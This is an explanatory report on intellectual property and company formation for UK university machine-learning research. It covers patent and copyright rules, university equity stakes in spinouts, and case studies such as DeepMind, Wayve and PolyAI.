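The method is usually the hardest part of a machine-learning project to own. Copyright covers the paper that describes an algorithm and the code that implements it, but anyone who understands the algorithm can write a new program that does the same thing. Only a patent can prevent that. Under section 2 of the *Patents Act 1977*, an invention must be new, and inventors can destroy that novelty themselves by publishing a paper or by giving a talk to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. A student who posts a paper online before filing a patent application usually loses the chance of a British patent, although American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply.

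The method must also be something that the law allows people to patent. UK law excludes computer programs "as such". For almost twenty years, courts and examiners applied a test from a 2006 case, Aerotel. They identified what the invention had contributed and decided whether that contribution was more than a program. The UK Supreme Court ended the use of this test on 11 February 2026 in *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026). The applicant had trained a neural network to match measurable properties of media files, such as the tempo of a piece of music, to people's emotional responses. According to JUVE Patent's *Emotional Perception and 8 New Square reopen AI case at Supreme Court*, the court held that a neural network is a computer program but that the exclusion doesn't apply to an invention that needs physical hardware, however ordinary.

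Any practical machine-learning system needs hardware, so the exclusion should now stop few applications. The difficulty now comes at the next stage. Before examiners judge whether an invention is inventive, they must set aside any features that do not contribute to its technical character, according to Faegre Drinker's *UK Supreme Court Sets New Standard for AI Patentability* (2026). A network that sharpens medical scans will probably keep most of its features, but a general-purpose training algorithm may lose its most inventive part because examiners may class it as mathematics.

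Copyright in source code arises as soon as someone writes it, without registration. A Cambridge lecturer keeps the copyright in research software, even if the university owns a patent on the method inside it. Oxford claims software written by its staff if it may have commercial potential, and claims such software from students if one of the exceptions applies. Research code often has several authors, so a company may need permission from more than one owner, including a visitor who never signed anything.

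Trained weights are the numbers that a neural network learns from data, and they can cost far more to produce than the code. It is unclear whether copyright covers them, because the training process sets their values rather than a person. Oxford claims "works generated by computer hardware or software owned or operated by the University". This description fits weights trained on a university cluster, but Oxford can own the copyright only if one exists. Secrecy and contracts may matter more, since whoever holds the file can refuse to share it or attach conditions.

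Copyright protects a dataset only if someone used creative judgment in selecting or arranging its contents. UK law gives a separate database right to whoever invested substantially in collecting or checking the data, which may be the university. When Cambridge acquires this right as the investor, it gives each creator a free licence and promises to transfer the right if all of them ask for it together. Neither right removes the conditions attached to the original data. If a hospital supplied scans for research only, a company can't train a commercial product on them, regardless of who compiled the dataset.

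In an open-source release, the copyright owner licenses anyone to use, change and share the code on certain terms. A student who releases university-owned code without permission may therefore have given users an invalid licence. At Cambridge, a head of department can authorise the release of code that the university owns. Permissive licences let companies put the code into closed commercial products, while "copyleft" licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. A founder who has released code under a permissive licence can't, in practice, stop competitors from using that version.

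Much of what a company wants from a researcher is know-how, such as which experiments failed or which settings keep training stable. Graduates can take their general skill and experience anywhere, but they may owe a duty of confidence over particular secrets, which can be hard to separate from general skill. Oxford claims know-how associated with the other property it owns, while Cambridge leaves know-how with its staff.

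Vague contracts over know-how can lead to expensive disputes decades later. *University Spin-offs* (Lambert, 2026) describes one in physics. In 1991 Queen Mary College in London sold QMC Instruments, which made far-infrared detectors, and gave it an exclusive licence to all know-how, designs and computer programs for "cooled detector technology", including any that the college developed in future. The researchers later moved to Cardiff, where some of them set up a second company, and QMC Instruments sued the new company over the sale of filters. In November 2025 the High Court refused to decide the case without a trial, because the 1991 agreements did not define a vital term or make clear what kinds of intellectual property they covered. The judge told the parties to try mediation and ordered QMC Instruments to pay £179,000 towards the other side's costs, before any trial had begun.

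### A founder who rewrites the research code

Suppose a doctoral student at Oxford, on a UKRI studentship, devises a faster way to train image-recognition models. The student runs the experiments on the department's computers, posts a paper online with the supervisor as co-author, and releases the code under a permissive licence. After graduating, the student founds a company, and its engineers rewrite the software from scratch.

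If nobody applied for a patent before the paper appeared, the company can use the published method without the university's permission. If the university applied first and gets its patent, the company would need a licence or an assignment even if it rewrote the code, because a patent covers the method whatever program carries it out. The University of Oxford should have the chance to apply, because its *Council Regulations 7 of 2002* (2002) require researchers, including students, to report commercially exploitable work to their head of department.

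The university probably owns the copyright in the original code, since the student used its equipment. Engineers who work only from the paper don't infringe that copyright, but a line-by-line translation into another programming language might. The permissive licence would allow a translation if the university authorised the release and the company meets the licence's conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. Rewriting the code therefore helps most when the release was unauthorised or the licence was restrictive. The company can avoid questions about the old weights and dataset by training a new model on data it has the right to use.

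Unpublished work is a greater risk. If the student thought of an improvement before graduating and left it out of the paper, the university may own it and could still apply for a patent. Founding the company later doesn't change the date of the invention, which the student's notebooks and code history may show. At Cambridge, a student who devised the improvement alone would own it, unless a sponsor's contract gave it to someone else.

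DLA Piper's *Ownership of IP part 1* advises anyone who buys or invests in student-created intellectual property to check which university policy applied. The founder can make this easier by asking the university to confirm in writing that it claims no rights to the work. Oxford's statute allows the university to waive its rights by written agreement. Founders should ask before looking for investors, because they are in a weak position to negotiate the university's price when a funding round is about to close.

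## How a university and its researchers form a company

A researcher needs a university's agreement to build a company on work that the university partly owns. The fullest account of how they reach agreement is the *Independent Review of University Spin-out Companies*, written for the government by Irene Tracey, the vice-chancellor of Oxford, and Andrew Williamson, the managing partner of the investment firm Cambridge Innovation Capital. An annex, *Independent Review of University Spin-outs*, gives the results of a survey of 620 founders. DSIT, the science ministry at the time, published both in 2023.

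The survey is the best source on founders' experience, but it wasn't a random sample, because nobody had a full list of spinouts to draw from. Founders from Oxford gave 19% of the responses, although Oxford had 8% of active spinouts. Computing departments produced 8% of the companies. Just over half of the founders were professors or leaders of research projects when they formed their companies, and only 7% were doctoral students.

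### From disclosure to a choice of route

The process starts with an invention disclosure, in which a researcher tells the technology transfer office about a result that might have commercial value. The researcher largely decides when to do this, but if the paper is already online, it may be too late for a patent.

The office and the researcher then assess the market for the idea. The office decides whether to apply for a patent, which the university pays for. The researcher and the office then decide together whether to license the technology to an existing company or form a new one, although 34% of the founders in the survey said the office played no part in that choice. If the technology is not ready for either, the researcher may first look for a grant to develop it.

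Before the university can license anything, it has to establish what it owns. Its staff trace who did the research and who paid for it, sometimes across decades and several institutions. Know-how takes longer to trace than patents because researchers record it less formally. Outside funders may also have to consent. Charities and other third-party funders have an interest in 10% to 20% of new spinouts, and Tracey and Williamson asked them to reply to requests for consent within 30 days. UKRI requires no consent and takes no share of the income, so a project funded only by a UKRI studentship avoids this step, while a medical AI project with money from the National Institute for Health and Care Research has to go through it.

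Joint ownership of intellectual property by several universities is a less common obstacle than investors suggest. Tony Hickson noted in *Deepening University-Investor Links*, his February 2026 review for UKRI, that only 91 of the 2,307 companies then on the spinout register used intellectual property from more than one university. Hickson runs commercialisation at Cancer Research UK and previously headed the company that did this for Imperial College London.

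### Licence, assignment and the term sheet

The university can license its rights to the new company, often exclusively, or assign them to it. If a company with a licence fails, the university still owns the technology and can usually license it to someone else. Assignment makes the company the owner, which investors and later buyers may find simpler, but the university could struggle to get the technology back if the company fails. Either way, the university will want its researchers to remain free to use the work in further research. In the survey, 65% of founders had agreed with the transfer office both to spin out and to license intellectual property, while 11% had made no commercial agreement with it.

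The two sides record the main terms in a term sheet, a short document that lawyers later turn into contracts. It sets out the university's equity stake and any royalties (a percentage of sales), milestone payments (sums due when the company reaches a set goal) and fees. Shares are usually the main form of payment. Of the founders who answered the question, 63% paid their university no royalties, and most of the others paid 5% of sales or less. Only 17% paid an upfront fee, and the median fee was £50,000. Control can matter as much as money, and 65% said the university required a seat on the board, an observer at its meetings, or both.

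The founders, the transfer office and often the first investor negotiate these terms. This can be uncomfortable for founders, because the office that has been advising them now bargains for the university. Opening offers are one cause of delay. Founders reported that universities first asked for an average of 34% of the company and ended up with an average of 24%, and 29% of founders said the university had opened at 50% or more. Among founders who gave both figures, 53% said the university's final stake was the same as its first offer. Some of those first offers were presumably reasonable, and some founders may not have known they could bargain.

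Inexperienced lawyers and investors also slow spinout deals by challenging standard terms. Some universities avoid much of this argument by publishing express terms that founders can accept without changes.

### Dividing the founders' shares

Universities usually leave the founders to divide the remaining shares among themselves. The Royal Academy of Engineering looked at 144 of the most successful spinouts since 2010, those that had raised at least £10 million or reached a valuation of £100 million. The founders split their shares unequally in 63% of them and equally in 34%. Chief executives tended to get the most, averaging 46% of the founders' shares across a wider group of about 1,200 companies.

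Investors want most of the shares to go to the people who will work in the company full time. A professor who stays at the university keeps a salary, while a former student who leaves to run the company may have no other income. But the professor may have done much of the research and may also be the student's supervisor, which makes it hard for the student to ask for a larger share. One founder told the Academy that they had agreed to a 50/50 split with their supervisor in 2017, as a postdoctoral researcher, and only later appreciated what it meant to be the one who had left the university.

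The Academy also examined 575 applications to its fellowships for researchers who are founding companies. In 9% of them, at least one co-founder held shares but planned to spend no time on the company. In about a third of those cases, the absent co-founders held at least as large a stake as the lead applicant, who was expected to join full time. Founders can reduce this problem with reverse vesting, an agreement under which someone who leaves early gives up some of their shares.

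Hickson reports that student visas prohibit international students from forming a company, being self-employed or holding more than 10% of a company's equity, and that many learn this only after they enrol. A doctoral student from abroad may therefore have to change visa before taking a founder's share.

The founders also need someone to run the company. Half of the spinouts in the survey hired a chief executive from outside, most often because none of the academics wanted the job. At Machenta, an Imperial spinout, the chief executive is its founder, Edward Johns, a professor whose laboratory spent six years studying how robots could learn physical tasks as people do. The company's model, trained entirely in simulation, lets a robot learn a task from one demonstration. Machenta raised £40 million in seed funding, Carrillo (2026) reported in *Imperial robotics AI spinout Machenta breaks seed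 funding record raising £40 million*.

### Approval, incorporation and the first investment

Once the parties agree terms, the university has to approve them. It must check that the deal complies with charity law and the rules on public subsidies, and manage conflicts of interest for staff who will work for both the university and the company. Contributors to DSIT's review said that some universities leave approval to academic committees that meet irregularly and include no commercial experts. Tracey and Williamson recommended that universities let named individuals approve standard deals.

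Founders incorporate a company, or legally create it, by registering it at Companies House, the government's company registry. They usually do this before signing the intellectual property agreement, so the university's shares often appear only in a later filing. Some founders incorporate too soon in order to apply for grants open only to companies, and can be left with a company that has no product and too little money to develop one. As an alternative, the University of Birmingham lets a venture trade as a division of the university first.

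The first investor may invest before or after the company is incorporated. Many investors want side agreements on the professor's consultancy work, access to laboratories and rights to future improvements. The university must approve each of these, so a founder who already has an investor can still wait months for the money.

Matter Machine, a University of Liverpool spinout, uses AI and laboratory chemistry to find new inorganic materials. Its founder, Matt Rosseinsky, is a professor of chemistry. Gordon Sanghera, who co-founded and formerly led the sequencing company Oxford Nanopore, has joined to lead its commercial strategy. The company closed a £4 million round in October 2026, according to *Spin-out secures £4M to accelerate AI-powered materials discovery* (Stamper, 2026). The investment company IP Group led the round. Other investors included Northern Gritstone, which backs spinouts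 from northern universities, and the University of Liverpool Enterprise Fund.

The university may therefore have acquired shares in Matter Machine in two ways. Its fund invested money in the round, on the same footing as other investors, and the university may also have received shares in exchange for its intellectual property. Licences normally stay private, but Companies House filings show who owns a company's shares. According to the Academy, Liverpool took an average of 27% for intellectual property in 12 spinouts between 2020 and 2025. That average is only a rough guide to what it would take in any one company.

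The founders in the survey took an average of 11 months to get from deciding to form a spinout to the last signature. The most common answer was four to six months, but 10% waited more than 18, so a minority of very slow deals raised the average. The total is longer if measured from disclosure. Nobody has comprehensive data on how long each step takes, but the review examined 17 cases with five transfer offices and concluded that finding co-founders, securing investment, settling the role of university staff and checking patents all affected the time.

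### The USIT Guide and the case for lower stakes in software

In April 2023 TenU, a group of university technology transfer offices, published the University Spinout Investment Terms (USIT) Guide. TenU wrote it for the life sciences and recommended that a university take a stake of 10% to 25% in a company that licenses a patent and gets a lot of support. The guide treats a deal as a whole, so a university that takes a stake at the top of the range should not also take the highest royalties and milestone payments.

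Tracey and Williamson endorsed that range in November 2023 and added a recommendation of 10% or less for companies whose only intellectual property is software, with hardware companies somewhere in between. They rejected a single cap for all universities because they expected it to have unintended consequences. The government accepted all their recommendations.

They gave two main reasons for the lower figure. Software needs less capital and university support than a drug, which may take ten years of laboratory work. The intellectual property is also easier to work around, because a company can often rewrite research code but can't sell a patented molecule without the patent. Most of a software company's value comes from its founders improving the product with customers after they leave the university.

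The second reason also gives software founders more bargaining power. If a university asks for 30% of a company that could manage without its licence, the founders may leave without the licence. In the survey, 29% of founders said they would have started a company even if the university had owned no relevant intellectual property.

Not all AI companies belong in the software category. One that sells a language tool clearly does, but one that uses machine learning to design drugs may depend on patents, rare data and years of laboratory work, so a university could reasonably ask for a larger stake. Tracey and Williamson allowed for such cases and mentioned AI by name. That flexibility is sensible, but it also lets universities argue that almost any AI company is an exception.

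By February 2026, 69 universities had adopted the guide. Research England no longer routinely updates the list of adopters, and nobody checks whether they follow the guide. The Academy found that some did not. In about 11% of the applications to its fellowships in March 2025, the university planned to take a stake of more than 25% while saying it followed best practice. The proportion of such applications fell to about 3% in September 2025 and to zero in March 2026. The fall is encouraging, but it comes from a single programme whose applicants may have had better advice than most.

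The Academy considers three of the review's eleven recommendations met: the spinout register, more money for proof-of-concept work, and better support for founders. It rates seven as in progress and one as incomplete, which is to give spinouts more weight in the national assessment of university research. Its rating for founder support looks generous, because the main evidence is a new Innovate UK programme that wasn't designed for spinouts, and the government has not published the map of existing support that it promised in 2023.

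### How much universities take

For its 2026 report, the Academy used a new method to measure equity stakes. Dealroom began with 2,025 spinouts and kept only those founded since 2015. It excluded companies in which the university held no shares (about a third of the total), those wholly owned by a university, and those with incomplete filings, which left 776. It then used Companies House filings to identify the shares the university received for intellectual property and related support, leaving out shares that anyone had bought.

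The average university stake was 25% in 2023 and 16% in 2025. The 2025 median was lower, at 11%, because a few large stakes raised the average. The 2025 figures are provisional, since some companies had not yet filed, and they cover only companies in which a university took a stake. If a third of new spinouts still give the university nothing, the average across all of them would be closer to 11%.

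| Type of company | Recommended university stake | Average stake, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 10–25% | 20% |
| Hardware | About 10–15% | 14% |
| Software | 10% or less | 17% |

Software is the only group whose average university stake is above the recommended range, and its average is higher than that of hardware when it should be lower. Some universities may be ignoring the recommendation, but some of the 2024 companies probably agreed terms before it appeared, and others may combine software with drug research. The averages also leave out companies in which universities took no shares. If such companies are more common in software, leaving them out raises the software average most and could exaggerate the problem.

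Earlier editions of the Academy's report gave lower figures for past years, because Beauhurst, the company that supplied the data, took each university's stake from the first annual filing that listed shareholders. Dealroom found that about 30% of companies had already sold shares to investors by then, whereas the Academy had assumed that few would have. If a university receives 25 of a company's first 100 shares and an investor buys 25 new ones before the filing, the filing shows the university with 25 of 125 shares, or 20% instead of 25%. The earlier editions also left out companies in which the university held more than half of the shares, and shares that affiliated investment funds received for intellectual property.

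Using the old series, Tracey and Williamson said in 2023 that the average stake had fallen to around 18%. In the corrected series, it was still 25% that year, so most of the fall came later and was steeper than previously thought. The timing is consistent with the guide and the review having lowered stakes, but other pressures may have contributed, and stakes had already begun to fall before 2023.

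University stakes also vary widely around the national average. Between 2020 and 2025, the average stake was 10% at Imperial, 13% at Cambridge, 19% at Oxford, 30% at Manchester and 43% at Leeds. The Leeds figure covers only 11 companies, and all of these averages include deals from before the reforms. Sheffield, for example, used to open negotiations at 50% to 60% but had moved to 5% to 20% by the 2023 review, and its average for the whole period was still 23%. Adding the non-cash shares that affiliated funds hold raises Oxford's average from 19% to 27%, but Imperial's only from 10% to 12%.

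### What a stake costs the founders

A difference of a few percentage points in the founders' initial stake shrinks as the company raises money. Suppose new investors buy 20% of the enlarged company in each of two investment rounds. Every existing owner keeps 80% of their previous percentage each time, or 64% after both rounds. Founders who start with 83%, because the university took 17%, finish with 53.1%, while those who start with 90% finish with 57.6%.

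| | University takes 10% | University takes 17% | University takes 43% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders at the start | 90% | 83% | 57% |
| Founders after one round | 72% | 66.4% | 45.6% |
| Founders after two rounds | 57.6% | 53.1% | 36.5% |
| Founders' proceeds from a £100 million sale | £57.6 million | £53.1 million | £36.5 million |
| University's proceeds | £6.4 million | £10.9 million | £27.5 million |

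The investors own 36% in every case. If the university takes a 17% stake instead of 10%, it costs the founders about £4.5 million on a £100 million sale, or £1.5 million each if three of them share equally. That is a lot of money for a person, but it is unlikely to decide whether someone starts a company. The university also wouldn't have to help much to make up for it, because the founders would do as well with the larger university stake if the extra support raised the sale price from £100 million to £108.4 million.

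But if the university took a 43% stake, the sale price would have to rise to about £158 million to compensate the founders, and they would lose their majority in the first funding round. An investor considering the company at that point would find that the people doing the work owned less than half of it, with more rounds to come.

The example leaves out shares set aside for employees, which reduce everyone's percentage further. It also assumes all shares have equal rights. Investors often negotiate the right to recover their money first, which matters more if the company sells for a low price.

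Hickson points out that American universities, which founders often say take only 5%, usually protect their stakes against dilution. By the same arithmetic, a 5% stake that stays at 5% through both rounds is worth as much as an ordinary stake that began at 7.8%. In the British survey, 75% of founders said the university's stake diluted with everyone else's, and 10% said it was protected.

### Whether high stakes deter investment

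Founders and investors argue that a large university stake weakens the founders' incentive to stay and leaves too little equity for later investors. Universities reply that they paid for the research environment and that their shares help fund support for the next company. The Russell Group (2024), which represents large research universities, says transfer offices usually make no profit and successful ventures fund support for new ventures.

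The founder survey partly supports both sides. Only 39% of founders thought their deal with the university was balanced and fair, and 43% disagreed. For deals with investors, 54% agreed and 15% disagreed. But at least 74% of the founders who received each type of help from the university found it useful, and 65% of those who got help with patents found it very useful. Another 19% of founders received nothing beyond the securing and licensing of intellectual property, and it is hard to see what justified a large stake in those cases.

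In DSIT's survey, 42% of founders said they would have preferred help with intellectual property alone, in return for a stake of about 10% and a small royalty. Another 27% wanted full support on terms more favourable to the university, and 18% wanted to proceed without the university's help. A university that offered the first two options would satisfy most of them. However, the survey can't show whether large university stakes deter people from founding companies, because it reached only those who had founded one and missed anyone who gave up during the negotiation.

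The universities' financial argument is weaker than it sounds. In 2021/22, UK universities made £86 million from selling shares in companies, and the six with the largest research spending received around 60% of it. For most of the others, income from equity is too irregular to pay for a permanent office. Tracey and Williamson therefore wanted universities in England to rely more on public innovation funding. The Russell Group also says that only one in ten spinouts fails, and credits reinvestment with helping to reduce failures. That rate is hard to reconcile with the spinout register. More than a quarter of the companies on it were no longer active in September 2025, although some of them had been acquired.

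Hickson concluded that there was "little evidence that equity levels alone deter founders or investors" and argued that access to capital matters more. The number of spinouts at Oxford and Cambridge rose when more local investment became available, and it seems to have changed little since the universities altered their equity policies. But these two universities are a poor test of whether large university stakes deter founders or investors, because both have many investors nearby and take smaller stakes than most. A further cut would probably have little effect there, even if a cut from 45% to 20% had a large effect elsewhere.

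The best test of how university stakes affect spinouts' fundraising is *The Burden of University Stakes for Spin-Outs* (Hellmann, Mulla and Qian, 2025), which uses ownership records of British spinouts. Simply comparing companies with large and small university stakes could mislead, because a university might take more of a company that needed more help, and such a company might have struggled to raise money anyway. The paper therefore uses the terms of a university's earlier spinouts to isolate the part of each stake that came from precedent. A company whose university has always asked for half will tend to give up more than a similar company elsewhere, for reasons unrelated to its own prospects.

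One study found that larger university stakes make it harder for spinouts to raise venture capital, probably because founders have less incentive to seek it. The effect was concentrated in universities with a history of taking high stakes. This result assumes that a university's past stakes affect a new spinout's fundraising only through the stake the university takes in it. If universities that take high stakes also tend to have slow technology transfer offices or few investors nearby, those problems may explain some of the effect.

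The same economists had been more reassuring two years earlier. Much of the case against worrying about equity comes from their preliminary draft, Hellmann, Mulla and Qian (2023), *How does Equity Allocation in University Spinouts affect Fundraising Success?* According to DSIT's review, the draft found that larger university stakes slightly reduced the chance of raising venture capital, but only among less science-intensive companies, and did not reduce the overall amount of investment. Oxford University Innovation, the university's own transfer office, publicised the draft in *Latest data shows University equity share has a limited effect*, which quoted Hellmann as saying that the data did not support the claim that high stakes make spinouts impossible to fund.

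Hickson cites neither paper in his discussion of equity, and the 2025 paper goes against his conclusion. They disagree less than this suggests, because Hickson also criticises universities that still demand very high stakes, and the 2025 paper finds the harm mainly at those universities. A university share of 10% or 15% is unlikely to put off a serious investor, but a share of 40% or more probably will. This is particularly relevant to software founders, since the 2023 draft found its effect among companies that depend less on science, which would include many AI firms.

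### The case for speed

Hickson wants universities and investors to spend less time on equity and more on shortening the process. Investors told him that universities had "overengineered" it. His main proposal is a national task force of universities, investors and lawyers to write standard term sheets and contracts for each sector, including software. UKRI would publish a list of the universities that use them. He wants their use to be voluntary because universities are independent and their deals vary.

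Templates should help most with AI software, where there are often no patents to check and few funders to consult. They would prevent some arguments over standard terms and make it cheaper to use a lawyer who has never worked on a spinout. But they wouldn't remove other causes of delay in the 2023 case studies, such as the difficulty of finding a chief executive or an investor. Investors may also insist on their own documents, as many do now.

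It will be difficult to tell whether any of this works. Hickson writes that forming a spinout currently takes 11 months, but that figure comes from the 2023 survey, whose respondents had founded their companies at various times before then. No newer figure appears to exist, so nobody knows whether the process has become faster since universities began to adopt the guide. Recording when each company on the spinout register started and completed the process would be an easy way to find out.

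Slow deals are especially damaging in AI because competitors can release several new models in 11 months. Investors in software were the most impatient of those Hickson interviewed. Some said they preferred to deal directly with founders and tried to avoid the university. This occasionally produced "sneak-outs", the field's term for companies that use university research without a formal agreement.

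## AI companies founded without a university licence

Few AI founders need a university licence to start a company. Only 17% of the venture-backed AI companies in the Academy's comparison are spinouts. Many founders of the others trained in the same departments as spinout founders, but they can usually build a product without anything the university owns.

### What an AI company needs from a university

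Researchers publish most machine-learning methods. SegNet, for example, is a program from Cambridge's engineering department that labels every pixel of a street scene with a category such as road, car or pedestrian. An encoder shrinks the picture in stages to a coarse map of what it contains, and a decoder expands that map to full size so that each pixel gets a label. Badrinarayanan, Kendall and Cipolla published the whole design in *SegNet*, first posted online in November 2015. They took the encoder's layout from VGG16, which Oxford researchers had published the year before. They didn't need Oxford's permission, and a company could build on their design in the same way.

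The code is often public too. The Cambridge group released its code for personal and research use only, and told companies on the code's public page, *caffe segnet*, to ask the authors for a commercial licence. But a good engineer could write a new version from the paper, or start from another network with a more permissive licence.

A startup can rent computing power by the hour from a cloud provider, so it doesn't need the department's machines either. The scarce asset is skill, such as knowing which method suits a problem or why a training run has failed. Founders take that skill with them when they leave, and a university can't license it.

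Barocal, a Cambridge spinout that makes heating and cooling systems, had much more reason to work with its university. Its technology replaces the gas in a refrigerator with solid materials that absorb and release heat as the pressure on them changes. It is based on fifteen years of research, which began as a joint project with two universities in Barcelona, according to Cambridge Enterprise's *Annual Review 2025* (2026). Cambridge Enterprise, the university's technology transfer office, helped protect the intellectual property, assess the market and write the business plan. Even with all the published papers, a rival would still have to make and test the materials and avoid the patents.

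Some AI researchers choose the formal route anyway. Trismik, another Cambridge spinout, tests language models with questions that get harder or easier depending on the model's answers, a technique from human intelligence testing. In 2024 the university gave the project £97,000 to turn a prototype into working software, and the company later raised £2.2 million. Its founders could perhaps have managed without a licence, but the early money and advice helped them.

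### Four routes to a company

The shortest route is to start a company straight after a doctorate. The founders check that the university has no claim on their work, register the company, divide all the shares among themselves and show investors a demonstration. They skip the university's invention disclosure, term sheet and committee, but they also give up its help and have no income between the last stipend payment and the first investment.

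Founder programmes help people who lack a co-founder or money. Entrepreneur First, which Matt Clifford and Alice Bentinck started in London in 2011, selects individuals before they have a company. Participants pair up, test an idea and change partners if it isn't working. The programme then invests in the most promising pairs in return for shares, so the founders give equity to an investor instead of a university. Conception X works with doctoral students who stay enrolled while they develop a venture, and it takes no equity.

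There is little evidence of how well these programmes work. Entrepreneur First lists successful companies, including PolyAI and AccuRx, which makes communication software for healthcare, but the list doesn't show how many participants never formed a company. Cambridge has published a fuller count for SYNC, its programme for matching co-founders. The 33 participants in the first group formed five startups, three of which had secured investment by the time of the annual review. Cambridge Enterprise also claims that companies in START, its programme for very young startups, progress three times faster than they would alone, but nobody can observe their progress without the programme. A fair test would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. No such study of Entrepreneur First or Conception X appears to exist.

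In a third route, a researcher joins a large laboratory such as Google DeepMind, learns to run projects too expensive for a university, builds a reputation and then leaves to found a company. The founder cannot take the employer's inventions, code or secrets. By then, the founder's former university is unlikely to have a claim to the new company's technology. Investors may offer far more than they would offer a new graduate, because they can judge the founder on several years of results.

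In the fourth route, a large company buys a startup mainly for its people. The buyer may close the product or absorb it, and often makes part of the payment depend on the founders staying for several years. In October 2014 Google bought two startups founded by Oxford researchers, Dark Blue Labs and Vision Factory, and hired seven people. Three of them were professors who kept part-time posts at the university. In 2019 Facebook bought Atlas ML, an Entrepreneur First company that made free tools for machine-learning researchers.

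VC Breakfast Club, an investment newsletter, reports that the German manufacturer Bosch bought the British driverless-car company Five in 2022, after Five had given up on running robotaxis and turned to selling software. The newsletter links the deal to established carmakers' rush to acquire AI staff.

A university shareholder may earn little from such a sale. If the buyer offers £10 million for the shares and £20 million in pay to keep the team, a university with 10% of the shares gets £1 million. Sometimes a company hires the team without buying the shares. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the American company Inflection AI and paid for a licence to its models. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority treated the arrangement as a merger but cleared it.

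### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis and Legg had met as postdoctoral researchers at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, a group at University College London (UCL) that studies how brains and machines learn. Hassabis's doctorate, also from UCL, was about memory and imagination in the human brain. Legg wrote his in Switzerland, on how to define and measure machine intelligence. This research gave them ideas about how to build intelligent machines, but no working system for UCL to license.

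Their early investors included Founders Fund, an American venture capital firm, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. DeepMind published its first famous result, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in December 2013. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. DeepMind's program learned to play seven video games from the pixels on the screen and the score, and played three of them better than an expert human. The company's own researchers did this work three years after its founding, so DeepMind owned it.

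Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

There is no public sign that UCL licensed anything to DeepMind or held shares in it. Charities paid for much of the founders' time at the university. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation, set up by the businessman and former science minister David Sainsbury, provides core funding for UCL's Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, and the medical charity Wellcome funded Hassabis's fellowship. British taxpayers helped fund UCL itself, but no research council grant is known to have paid for the technology DeepMind sold.

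### Wayve

Alex Kendall, one of SegNet's three creators, did his doctorate at Cambridge under Roberto Cipolla from 2014 to 2017. The University of Cambridge Department of Engineering, in *New smartphone-based system teaches machines to see*, set out three questions that the designers of a driverless car must answer: where it is, what is around it and what it should do next. SegNet dealt with the second. To answer the first, Kendall and Cipolla built a system that worked out its position and orientation from a single colour photograph. They tested it along a kilometre of King's Parade in central Cambridge, where it was accurate to within a few metres and a few degrees. It could also work indoors and in tunnels, where satellite navigation fails.

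Kendall founded Wayve in 2017 to try to answer the third question. His co-founder was Amar Shah, who was working in Zoubin Ghahramani's machine-learning group, and both were doctoral students at the time. Kendall thought that detailed maps, laser sensors and handwritten rules would make driverless cars too hard to expand to new places, so Wayve trained a network to make driving decisions from what its cameras saw. According to Eclipse, an American investor in the company, Kendall took the wheel on early test drives whenever the car made a mistake, and the team trained the next version on his corrections. Wayve was then about 20 people in a garage.

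Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor, was an early investor in Wayve, according to Sonr's *Wayve overview*, a consultancy's profile of the company. He therefore appears to have had a personal stake in Wayve, whether or not the university did. Fortune (2024) reported that Wayve raised $1 billion in May 2024 in a round led by the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, after earlier rounds totalling $300 million. Wayve raised another $1.5 billion in February 2026 from investors including Mercedes-Benz and Nissan, according to Business Weekly's *Wayve raises fresh Series D cash* (2026). In August 2026, Wayve and Uber obtained licences for robotaxis in London, according to headlines collected by the data firm Beauhurst.

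Trinity College, where Kendall was a student, describes Wayve as based on technology he researched at Cambridge, but the university seems to have owned little or none of that technology. Cambridge leaves the copyright in research software with the people who write it, which is consistent with SegNet's developers offering commercial licences themselves. The university could have asked Kendall to assign his share of any joint invention, but there is no public evidence that it did. It also let him keep working there. Kendall said in the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Wayve unveils self-driving car trials in central London* that he felt lucky that he could "start a business, raise venture capital, and still retain a research position".

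Little of the direct funding seems to have come from the British state. Toyota began funding the work behind SegNet in 2007, according to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Alumni stories*. Kendall's doctorate was supported by a scholarship from the Woolf Fisher Trust, a charity in his home country, New Zealand. Public money still helped pay for the department and its professors, as it did at UCL.

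### PolyAI

PolyAI's founders came from a Cambridge research group that had already produced a formal university spinout, VocalIQ. Steve Young, a professor of engineering, and Blaise Thomson founded VocalIQ, whose software held spoken conversations with people. Cambridge Enterprise's *University Venturing* (2026) reports that the university invested in the company, which had raised only £1.1 million when Apple bought it in 2015 and used its software in the voice assistant Siri. Nikola Mrkšić was VocalIQ's first employee. He joined about 18 months before the sale, according to Tech.eu's *Profile* (2025), and was also doing a doctorate under Young, according to Norton's *In Focus* (2025).

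The group worked on keeping track of what a caller wants, a basic problem in automated conversation. If a caller changes the time of a restaurant booking, the system has to update it while keeping the earlier request for cheap Italian food. Earlier systems relied on handwritten lists of synonyms, so someone had to specify that "cheap", "budget" and "inexpensive" meant the same thing. *Neural Belief Tracker* (2017), by Mrkšić and four colleagues, instead used word vectors, which are sets of numbers, learned from large amounts of text, that place words with related meanings close together. Their system performed as well as the best ones that used handwritten lists. Two of the five researchers worked for Apple by then, so Cambridge would have been unlikely to own the whole method even if it had claimed a share.

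Mrkšić founded PolyAI with Tsung-Hsien Wen and Pei-Hao Su, whom he had met at Cambridge. The three had worked at Apple, Google and Facebook respectively. They registered the company on 6 November 2017, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for POLYAI LIMITED*, and went through Entrepreneur First. Other early backers included the British venture firms Passion Capital and Amadeus Capital Partners.

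PolyAI now sells voice assistants that answer calls for more than 100 large organisations. In its report on the company's £64 million funding round, BusinessCloud said PolyAI had raised over $200 million in total and moved its headquarters to New York. Mrkšić had already said in Tech.eu's *Our future is predominantly American* (2025) that PolyAI would keep its British office, but that questions about where a startup is headquartered had become superfluous.

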